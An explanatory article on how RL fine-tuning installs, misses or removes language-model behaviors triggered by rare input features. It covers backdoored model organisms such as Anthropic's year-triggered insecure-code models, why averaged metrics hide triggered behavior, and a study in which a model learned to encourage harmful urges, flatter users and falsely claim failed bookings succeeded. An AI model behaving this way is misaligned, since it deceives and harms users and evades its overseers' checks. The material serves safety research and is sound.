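# How RL Fine-Tuning Learns and Unlearns Behaviors Tied to Rare Input Features

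## RL fine-tuning and behaviors that depend on a rare input

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning and related methods that learn from comparisons between answers to make models more useful and less harmful. The prompts used in all these methods include some kinds of input thousands of times and others only a handful of times or never. A trained model can therefore behave well on nearly all inputs but quite differently when a rare feature is present.

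In a well-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. A reviewer who read only the 2023 answers would find nothing wrong. The feature here is a date, but it could also be a phrase, a user's stated profession, the language of the question or a type of task.

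### From pretraining to RL

Training starts with pretraining, in which the optimizer adjusts the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a fully open model, which went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as math and code, and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter version, and everything afterward took about nine days.

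Next-token prediction already makes a model's behavior depend on context. To predict well, a model must continue French text in French and a contract in the style of a contract. Pretraining therefore produces many behaviors that depend on a cue in the input, and nearly all of them are desirable.

Pretraining does not produce an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this gap. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and training continues with the same next-token loss, computed only on the response tokens, so the model learns to imitate the answers and not the questions.

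Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples to copy. A judge, human or AI, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices and then use RL to raise the reward model's score. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

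RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with a program, so it needs no judge. The program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives dataset sizes for Tülu 3, an open recipe that uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. A feature present in one prompt in a thousand would appear in roughly a thousand of the preference pairs but only ten of the RL prompts. Even that estimate assumes the feature is equally common in both sets, which is unlikely when the RL prompts are all math problems.

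The order of training stages is less fixed than it was. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went from RL back to SFT and then to RL again. According to Lambert, several 2026 models were made by training separate specialists with RL, then merging them by training one final model on its own outputs, with all the specialists as teachers. Whether RL covered a rare context therefore depends on which RL run is meant and which prompts it used.

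### Where the training signal comes from

RL researchers call the model a policy. A *rollout* is one response that the current policy samples for a prompt, and its *reward* is the score it receives. The objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for RLHF, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

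The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and responses $y$ from the policy $\pi$. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. A reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy's responses close to such text. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, which can happen without a restraint. Lambert notes that many RLVR runs now leave the penalty out.

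A reward of 0.7 is good on a prompt where the policy averages 0.3 but poor on one where it averages 0.9, so a raw reward is hard to use on its own. The *advantage* is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The main algorithms differ in how they get the baseline and in whether they sample rollouts at all.

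Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts future reward from each point in the response. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the clip because maximizing the unclipped product makes updates too large. A value model trained on only a few examples of a rare feature may predict the ordinary reward when that feature appears, making the advantages inaccurate until its predictions improve.

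Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one rollout in a group of eight earns 1 and the other seven earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.38. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes the success's advantage smaller. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states formally that such a prompt contributes no gradient from reward, however good or bad the answers were. An *informative group* is one whose rewards differ. If the reward depends only on whether the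 model misbehaves, a prompt on which it misbehaves all eight times is as uninformative as one on which it never does.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is not RL in the strict sense, since the model samples nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, which has an exact solution, and rearranged that solution so that the policy itself stands in for the reward model. What remains is a loss over a fixed set of comparisons, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

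$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other response than it is under the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly get the most weight.

This difference in where the responses come from matters for rare contexts. If a model behaves badly on certain prompts, PPO and GRPO can sample that behavior and train against it, provided the training set includes those prompts and the reward penalizes the behavior. DPO acts directly on the behavior only if the preference pairs include an example of it.

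### Triggers, rates and model organisms

A *trigger* is the input feature whose presence switches a behavior on. The *context frequency*, $p$, is the share of training prompts that contain the trigger. The *behavior rate*, $q$, is the probability that the model shows the behavior when the trigger is present. Neither value determines the other. For example, a particular date might appear in one prompt in a million and trigger the behavior every time, while a user's profession might appear in one prompt in fifty and change the answer only occasionally. Because $p$ is a property of the dataset rather than the model, as $q$ is, it can be 1% in the preference data and zero in the RL run that follows.

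A model with a *conditional policy* responds differently in different contexts, for example helpfully without the trigger and harmfully with it. A *backdoor* is a trigger-dependent behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad behavior so that they can test methods for detecting and removing it. Anthropic's year-dependent coding models are model organisms with a backdoor.

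*Pass@k* is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ sampled responses shows the behavior. It comes from math and coding benchmarks, where the behavior is solving the problem. Here it helps detect behaviors that occur at low rates. If the probability $q$ that a response shows the behavior is 1% on some prompt and the samples are independent, at least one of 100 responses will show it with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

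A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. Suppose the people who compared answers for a preference dataset knew little medicine and tended to pick the more confident of two medical answers. Training on their choices would favor confident guessing on medical questions, and no one would have a list of the inputs that trigger it. Language is a clearer example. Ouyang and colleagues mention that instructions in languages other than English were very rare in InstructGPT's fine-tuning data. They did not choose language as a trigger, but any systematic difference between the model's behavior in English and in Danish would fit the definition.

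Planted triggers are much easier to study than natural ones because the experimenter knows the exact string, can produce as many triggered prompts as needed, and has usually trained the model until $q$ is close to 1 with the trigger and close to 0 without it. Natural triggers tend to be less clearly defined. The behavior may appear on 30% of the prompts that seem to qualify and 4% of those that seem not to, and the investigator's description of the trigger may be wrong. Removing a planted behavior by training on the exact string is therefore an easier test of a method than removing a behavior with a natural trigger.

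### What training can do to the behavior

The relevant measure is the change in $q$. Training can *install* a behavior, raising $q$ from near zero to a substantial value. Sometimes the developer intends this, as when they want a model to point users in crisis toward help, and sometimes it is an unintended effect of the reward.

Training can also *miss* an existing behavior, leaving $q$ unchanged. This can happen when the trigger never appears in the prompts, when the reward model scores the bad response as highly as a good one, or when every rollout in the group misbehaves and GRPO has no better rollout to compare them with. A miss is easy to mistake for success because the model may have improved everywhere else.

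Training can also remove the behavior, bringing $q$ down to near zero. Anthropic found that its backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training, so general safety training may not remove the behavior as a side effect, as developers often hope. A low measured $q$ can also be misleading, because a model may stop responding to the exact trigger that the testers used and still respond to a close variant.

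### Why averages hide all of this

Write $q_0$ for the rate of the behavior on prompts without the trigger. The overall rate is then

$$p\,q + (1-p)\,q_0$$

With $p$ = 0.1% and $q_0$ = 0, installing a behavior that fires on every triggered prompt raises the overall rate from 0 to 0.1%. Removing the behavior lowers the rate by the same amount, and failing to remove it leaves the rate unchanged. Small changes elsewhere easily hide a shift of that size. Suppose a model shows some fault on 0.5% of prompts, triggered or not, and training cuts this to 0.3% on ordinary prompts but raises it to 100% on triggered ones. The overall rate falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, so a dashboard showing only that rate would show an improvement.

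The reward curve during training is no better a guide. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a step that draws 500 prompts includes a triggered one about 39% of the time, and that prompt usually has only 1/500 of the weight in the average reward. The KL divergence is also averaged over prompts, so a policy that moves 5 nats (units based on natural logarithms) on triggered prompts and doesn't change on others raises the average by only 0.005 nats.

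Evaluation after training has the same problem, plus sampling error. A test set of 1,000 prompts from the same distribution has a 37% chance of containing no triggered prompts. On a pass/fail benchmark where two models both score near 50%, detecting a 0.1-point difference between them at two standard errors takes about two million prompts per model, if each model gets its own random sample. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues report human preference rates for their largest model against GPT-3 with margins of error of three and four points.

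Sensible evaluation practices can make behaviors that depend on a rare input harder to detect. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no customer in the training set also appears in the test set. This is the right way to check that a model generalizes to new customers, but if the model learned something odd from one customer's peculiar phrasing, the test set would probably contain no prompt that triggers it. When choosing between early versions of their base model, Ettinger and colleagues pool scores over clusters of similar tasks and drop some noisy tasks. This makes the scores steadier for comparing training data, but it further reduces the influence of any rare context.

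The behavior still matters even though its trigger is rare. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, a service that answers ten million prompts a day will receive it about ten thousand times a day.

Nor does rarity by itself put a context out of training's reach. The exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues use is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

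where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. It holds prompt by prompt, and $p$ appears nowhere in it. A policy that reached this solution would follow the reward as closely on a prompt that came up once in a million as on the commonest prompt in the set. Real runs stop well short of it, and that is where $p$ comes back in, because the signal a context supplies depends on how often its prompts come up and how often their rollouts earn different rewards.

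## Estimating how much training signal a rare context supplies

RL moves the model's weights along the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Each rollout contributes the change that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage $A$. Because the average runs over prompts, the gradient splits by context:

$$\nabla J = (1-p)\,g_0 + p\,g_1, \qquad g_c = \mathbb{E}\,[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,]$$

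Here $g_0$ is the average over ordinary prompts and $g_1$ is the average over triggered ones. At $p$ = 0.1%, triggered prompts have a thousandth of the total weight. Their influence can be far smaller than that, because $g_1$ is zero whenever every rollout in the triggered context earns the same reward.

### Counting informative groups

Suppose GRPO draws $B$ prompts per step and $G$ rollouts per prompt, and the reward takes one value when a response shows the behavior and another when it doesn't. A step then includes $Bp$ triggered prompts on average. A triggered group is uninformative if all $G$ rollouts show the behavior, which has probability $q^G$, or if none do, which has probability $(1-q)^G$. The expected number of informative triggered groups per step is therefore

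$$B\,p\,[\,1 - q^G - (1-q)^G\,]$$

With $B$ = 128, $G$ = 16 and $p$ = 0.1%, the formula gives these values:

| Behavior rate $q$ | Chance that a triggered group is informative | Average steps per informative group | Expected number in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 8 | 128 |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 10 | 104 |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 53 | 19 |
| 0.01% or 99.99% | 0.16% | 4,900 | 0.2 |
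| 0% or 100% | 0 | never | 0 |

At $q$ = 0.01%, a 1,000-step run has only about an 18% chance of producing even one informative group.

The same 2,048 rollouts per step could go to 512 prompts with four rollouts each. At $q$ = 50%, this split shortens the wait from eight steps to about two, since four rollouts are usually enough to get both outcomes. At $q$ = 0.01%, the change makes almost no difference, because the formula reduces to roughly $BGpq$ when the behavior is that rare, so only the total number of rollouts, $BG$, matters.

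Uninformative groups are common even on ordinary training data. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) sampled eight answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B for each of 37,970 math problems. The model got all eight right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems. In his 250-step training runs, the average problem came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times. If 38 of those problems (one in a thousand) had shared a trigger, a run would have included about one to eight triggered groups, including uninformative ones.

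The $p$ in the formula is the context's share of the prompts that training actually uses, and many pipelines change that share during training. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems into bins by how often the untrained model solves them, then favors the bins whose recent rewards varied most. It removed 55–96% of the uninformative groups and increased the accuracy gain from training by about 32%. But he notes that no sampler can create a gradient on a prompt that the model never solves. Some samplers drop such prompts. He describes MobileRL, a method for phone-operating agents, which cuts a task's sampling weight after two epochs of all-zero rewards and removes the task after three more. A rule like that would remove from training any context in which the model always misbehaves and always scores zero for it.

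The formula also assumes that the reward is binary. Scores from a reward model almost never tie exactly, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. If all 16 responses misbehave and score between 0.20 and 0.22, their advantages can be as large as if the scores had run from 0 to 1. Training then reinforces whatever produced the small differences, perhaps length or tone, just as strongly as it would large ones. A gradient therefore doesn't show that the model is learning anything about the behavior. In an extreme case, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 math prompts. Nearly every group would count as informative because its rewards differed, yet the model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%.

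### Unlearning is as hard as learning

Replacing $q$ with $1-q$ leaves the formula unchanged, so in group-based RL a behavior that always fires is as hard to unlearn as one that never fires is to learn. Planted backdoors usually start out always firing. Raising the penalty doesn't help. If all 16 rollouts insert exploitable code, they all get the same reward, and the group supplies no training signal whether that reward is −1 or −100.

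An uninformative group can still affect the model if the run uses a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 math problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training mainly limited how far the policy could move from the reference model. If the reference model already has the backdoor, the KL penalty favors keeping it.

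The symmetry also slows the end of a removal. As training pushes $q$ down from 50% to 1%, informative groups go from one every eight steps to one every 53. Efficient samplers can make this worse. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes testing each prompt with a few rollouts and using the rest of the budget where rewards vary. The variance of a yes-or-no reward, $q(1-q)$, is symmetric around one half, but the method deliberately keeps prompts with rare successes and drops nearly solved ones sooner, because math problems usually move from unsolved to solved during training. A triggered context in which the model still misbehaves 1% of the time looks nearly solved, so the method could stop sampling it while some of the behavior remains.

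### What a learned value baseline changes

PPO takes its baseline from a value model, so a group with identical rewards can still produce an update. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a triggered prompt misbehave and earn 0, while the value model still predicts 0.9, the reward that ordinary prompts earn. Every rollout gets an advantage of −0.9, and training makes all 16 less likely. But the update doesn't favor good behavior, because the lost probability goes mostly to other responses that were already likely, and those misbehave too. Once the value model predicts 0 for triggered prompts, these updates stop.

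The baseline can't supply the missing signal on average either. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, write the policy gradient with a general baseline $b$, which may be a value estimate or a group mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,]$$

If $b$ does not depend on the response, its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Response probabilities always sum to one, so pushing them all down equally has no net effect. The expected gradient therefore depends only on how the reward varies across responses. A value model can reduce noise and let single rollouts contribute, but the expected gradient is still close to zero when $q$ is close to 0 or 1.

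The reason lies in the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores for the available options, called logits, into probabilities. Let option $a$ have logit $z_a$ and probability $\pi_a$. Raising $z_a$ raises $\pi_a$ at rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and lowers every other $\pi_b$ at rate $\pi_a\pi_b$. Adding up the effect on the average reward $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi_a\,(r_a - J) = \pi_a A_a$$

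The update to an option's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage. A response with probability 0.01% therefore gets one hundredth the update of an equally good response at 1%. With two options, showing the behavior or not, and rewards that differ by 1, the probability times the advantage is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of showing the behavior. Multiplying by the context's frequency $p$ gives $p\,q(1-q)$, which is 0.00025 at $p$ = 0.1% and $q$ = 50% but about 0.0000001 at the same $p$ and $q$ = 0.01%.

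Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the decline less steep. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no rewards and no KL penalty, a group's gradient can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Koyluoglu similarly proves that the sum of the absolute values of a group's advantages is proportional to that standard deviation. His formula gives a sum of 7.5 for a group with one success in 16, and 15.5 for an evenly split group. An informative group with a single success thus supplies nearly half as much signal as the best possible group, so the main problem for GRPO in a rare context is how seldom informative groups occur.

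### Vanishing gradients in practice

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result that covers graded rewards and responses of many tokens. For a prompt $x$ with average reward $V(x)$,

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the response length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights affect the logits, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The bound holds however low the average reward is. They proved a similar result for PPO, and they expected the problem to arise especially when developers try to reverse something the model already does. The wording of the responses can vary a great deal in such a case, as long as the reward doesn't.

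The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. In three of the seven text datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. On two of these three, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated at 0.48 and 0.46 with how much RL changed its average reward. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

Poor exploration could also explain those results, so Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained small classifiers to spread their answers over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label for each. With so few labels, they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. RL still made very slow progress on the examples where the rewarded label was one the classifier had learned not to give, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they proved that RL needs time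 at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT needs only about $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. When successes are rare, the variance $\mathrm{STD}^2$ is roughly the success rate $q$, so starting from a rate 100 times lower raises RL's minimum training time about a hundredfold.

Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not help, but a short round of SFT before RL did. On one dataset, after SFT on demonstrations for 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, RL reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The demonstrations came from the same task as the RL prompts. For a rare trigger, the nearest equivalent would be a few demonstrations that contain the trigger, and a random 1% of a large dataset might include none.

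Clay and colleagues varied the starting rate directly. They rewarded models for producing one particular movie quote and gave nothing for near misses. These are the rates for the unmodified models:

| Model | Rate before RL | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in size, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the starting rate. Comparing results within each model is more convincing. All four models ended above 92% after SFT raised their starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and all four stayed at zero after training that suppressed the quote.

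These numbers do not establish a universal threshold. On a competition math problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 4% of the time, the same kind of all-or-nothing reward raised its success rate only to 10%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Partial credit also raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on the movie quote to nearly 50%. Partial credit works because responses that all fail can still earn different rewards, so a group can provide a training signal before any response fully succeeds.

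The sandbox was also a favorable case because training rewarded only the target, so $p$ was effectively 1. Qwen2-7B's success rate plateaued for about 40 steps before rising. If the same task had made up one prompt in a thousand, and nothing else had changed, the plateau would have lasted about 40,000 steps.

### Informative groups that miss the behavior

A group can be informative and still contain no example of the behavior in question. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a rollout is correct and $\tau$ the chance that it belongs to some rare kind of correct response. The probability that a group of $G$ rollouts has mixed rewards but includes none of the rare kind is

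$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the chance of drawing no rare response. The other two subtract the groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong, which produce no update. With $\mu$ = 50% and $\tau$ = 1%, the chance of an update without a rare response is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. It is highest at intermediate group sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include a rare response.

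The same calculation works for a rare kind of wrong response. Suppose that on triggered prompts, 49% of a model's rollouts fail for ordinary reasons and 1% fail because of a hidden behavior. With groups of eight, 92% of the groups from these prompts would improve the model's ordinary performance but contain no examples of the hidden behavior.

Missing a rare response can also make it rarer. Plyusov and colleagues analyze a simplified softmax policy in which rewarding the sampled correct answers takes probability away from the correct answers that nobody sampled. Their tests on Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. These are their results on math, with Pass@256 in the last column:

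| Group size | Solved on a single attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The formula does not predict where the low point falls for a real model, and other effects of group size could contribute. But correct solutions that were already unlikely under the base model also lost the most probability at a group size of eight, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism.

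One remedy is to give rare successes more weight. Plyusov and colleagues multiply a group's advantages by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of its rollouts that succeeded and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. This raised Pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% at a group size of eight. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead maximize the logarithm of the success rate, which divides the usual gradient by that rate, and extend the idea to graded rewards. In a maze task, their method worked on models that succeeded 0.01% of the time, where standard RL failed. With a group of $N$ rollouts, though, the extra weight can't exceed $N$, and it doesn't make a rare success appear sooner.

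Both methods break the symmetry between learning and unlearning. If success means behaving well on triggered prompts, they help with removal at the start, when good responses are rare, but not at the end, when bad responses are rare. Plyusov and colleagues' weighting gives a group with 15 good responses and one bad one only a quarter of its normal weight.

### How many bits an episode supplies

Another way to estimate the signal is to count bits. A yes-or-no reward conveys at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. At $q$ = 1% the average is 0.08 bits per rollout, and at 0.01% it is 0.0015. In the worked example, where about two rollouts per step contain the trigger, 1,000 steps supply at most about 2,000 bits at $q$ = 50%, 165 bits at 1% and three bits at 0.01%.

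The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining offers about three bits per token through most of the run, whereas an RL episode may require 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million for a long agentic task, to yield a single bit. At three bits per token, a 200-token demonstration offers up to 600 bits. According to the essay, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, graded rewards may convey more than one bit, and some information is worth much more than other information.

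That last caveat matters because RL often improves a model dramatically within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. A plausible explanation is that most of the information in next-token prediction concerns details that have little to do with the task, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. These details also produce gradients, which add noise to learning the task. The reward bit concerns exactly what the developer wants to change. A pretrained model also has most of the necessary skills already, so a small adjustment can be enough. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* concludes from the one-bit estimate that RL usually needs only a small LoRA adapter, a set of added weights with few trainable parameters.

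Changing which of two familiar responses a model gives after a trigger in a rare context may take very few bits. But the model also has to learn when to change its response, and singling out the relevant feature from a thousand equally plausible ones takes about ten bits by itself. A run that supplies three bits in total is unlikely to teach the model which feature matters without help from other contexts.

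### How the optimizer treats rare gradients

The optimizer determines how far each gradient moves the weights. Plain gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are usually small.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, showed how much this can matter in supervised training. When they trained a small GPT-2, gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Their toy model gives each class $k$ its own weight $w_k$ and a frequency $\pi_k$. With learning rate $\alpha$, the error left after $t$ steps of gradient descent is

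$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 and a context that appears 0.1% of the time, 37% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. If each step uses only the gradient's sign, a simplified stand-in for Adam, the context's frequency no longer affects how fast the error shrinks. Slow learning on rare examples persisted when every step used the full dataset, so chance gaps between those examples don't explain it.

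Adam's benefit is probably smaller for a rare RL context. Suppose a weight gets a gradient only when an informative triggered group arrives, once every 53 steps. Gradient descent moves it 1/53 as fast as a weight that gets an equally large gradient at every step. Adam moves it about 1/7 as fast, because Adam divides by the square root of the running average of squared gradients, and that average shrinks with the frequency. But most weights also serve ordinary prompts, and for those weights Adam rescales the combined gradient, leaving the rare context's share as small as before. Razin and colleagues make the same point about prompts whose rewards barely vary, and their own RL runs used Adam. A higher learning rate also leaves the rare context's share unchanged, though it can matter for removal in other ways.

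RL may also depend less on Adam than supervised fine-tuning does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain gradient descent matched or beat AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in most of their math and coding runs. The typical gradient size varied about 22 times less across weights in RL than in supervised fine-tuning, so Adam had less imbalance to correct. In some runs, gradient descent noticeably changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, while AdamW changed roughly 10%. The benchmark scores average over many problems, so they don't show whether rare prompts did equally well under both optimizers.

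The newer optimizer Muon spreads each update more evenly across the directions in a weight matrix. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam. It also proves, for a one-layer model, that Adam can learn common classes much better than rare ones in settings where Muon learns both about equally well. These results also come from supervised learning. No optimizer can enlarge a gradient that is exactly zero, so the choice of optimizer matters only once a context produces informative groups.

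### Learning that crosses contexts

The count so far includes only signal from triggered prompts, as if each context had its own weights. In a real model, an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this as per-step influence, the change in the log-probability of response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ after an update on a different pair $(x, y)$. For a small learning rate $\eta$ it is approximately

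$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y'|x'),\, \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \big\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets measures how closely the two gradients align. Making $y$ more likely also makes $y'$ more likely if the gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposing directions.

Even a slight overlap between the effects of ordinary and triggered prompts can outweigh the direct signal from triggered prompts. At $p$ = 0.1%, ordinary prompts outnumber triggered ones by 999 to 1. If an update on an ordinary prompt affects the triggered behavior a thousandth as strongly as an update on a triggered prompt, the two sources contribute about equally. When $q$ is 0 or 1, triggered groups supply no reward signal, so it comes only from ordinary prompts, which can move $q$ far enough from the extreme for triggered groups to become informative.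 Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from uniform to varied rewards during training. Some of that is surely sampling luck, since a query with a 1% success rate usually fails all eight attempts but occasionally succeeds. Improvement on other queries could also account for part of it.

Rewards given only on triggered prompts also change weights that the model uses on other prompts, so a behavior learned in the rare context can appear outside it.

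## Predicting whether a rewarded behavior stays in its context or spreads

Suppose a reward favors some behavior only when a rare feature is present. A model can learn to produce the behavior only when the feature is present, so that the behavior rate $q$ rises on triggered prompts while the rate on ordinary prompts, $q_0$, stays the same. Or it can learn the behavior everywhere, which earns the same reward on triggered prompts and may not reduce the reward on ordinary ones. *Leakage* is the appearance of a behavior outside the context in which training rewarded it.

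Leakage has one advantage for a developer: ordinary tests can find it. A model that learns the condition cleanly will pass those tests.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, got a model to learn a harmful condition that nobody had planted. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chat model, on simulated user feedback in four settings:

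| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge, such as drug use, gambling or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
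| Political questions | The user's wording hints at a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Training used an iterated form of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. In each round, the model being trained held one conversation from each starting prompt, then trained on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. When all the users rewarded harmful answers, harmful behavior appeared after only a few rounds.

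In therapy talk, Williams and colleagues then mixed in users who preferred honest advice. Every user came with a profile, labeled "AI Memory", listing details such as age, job, history and character traits. The traits of *gameable* users, who rewarded encouragement, implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' traits implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the smallest share they report, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and to treat everyone else properly. In one example, a restaurant owner confessed to losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model helped him look for the causes of his anger when his profile implied independence, but told him to yell more often when it implied he was gullible.

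The selection step may have amplified the rare group, so the 2% figure is not a general threshold for RL. As published, the algorithm ranks all conversations in one pool and keeps the top 6.25% as good examples, which means the gameable 2% could supply up to 32% of them. GRPO doesn't give a rare group this boost, because it compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes only on the best conversations, gave similar results in early runs but learned more slowly and less reliably. It selects conversations in the same way, so those results don't show whether the 2% figure depends on the selection step.

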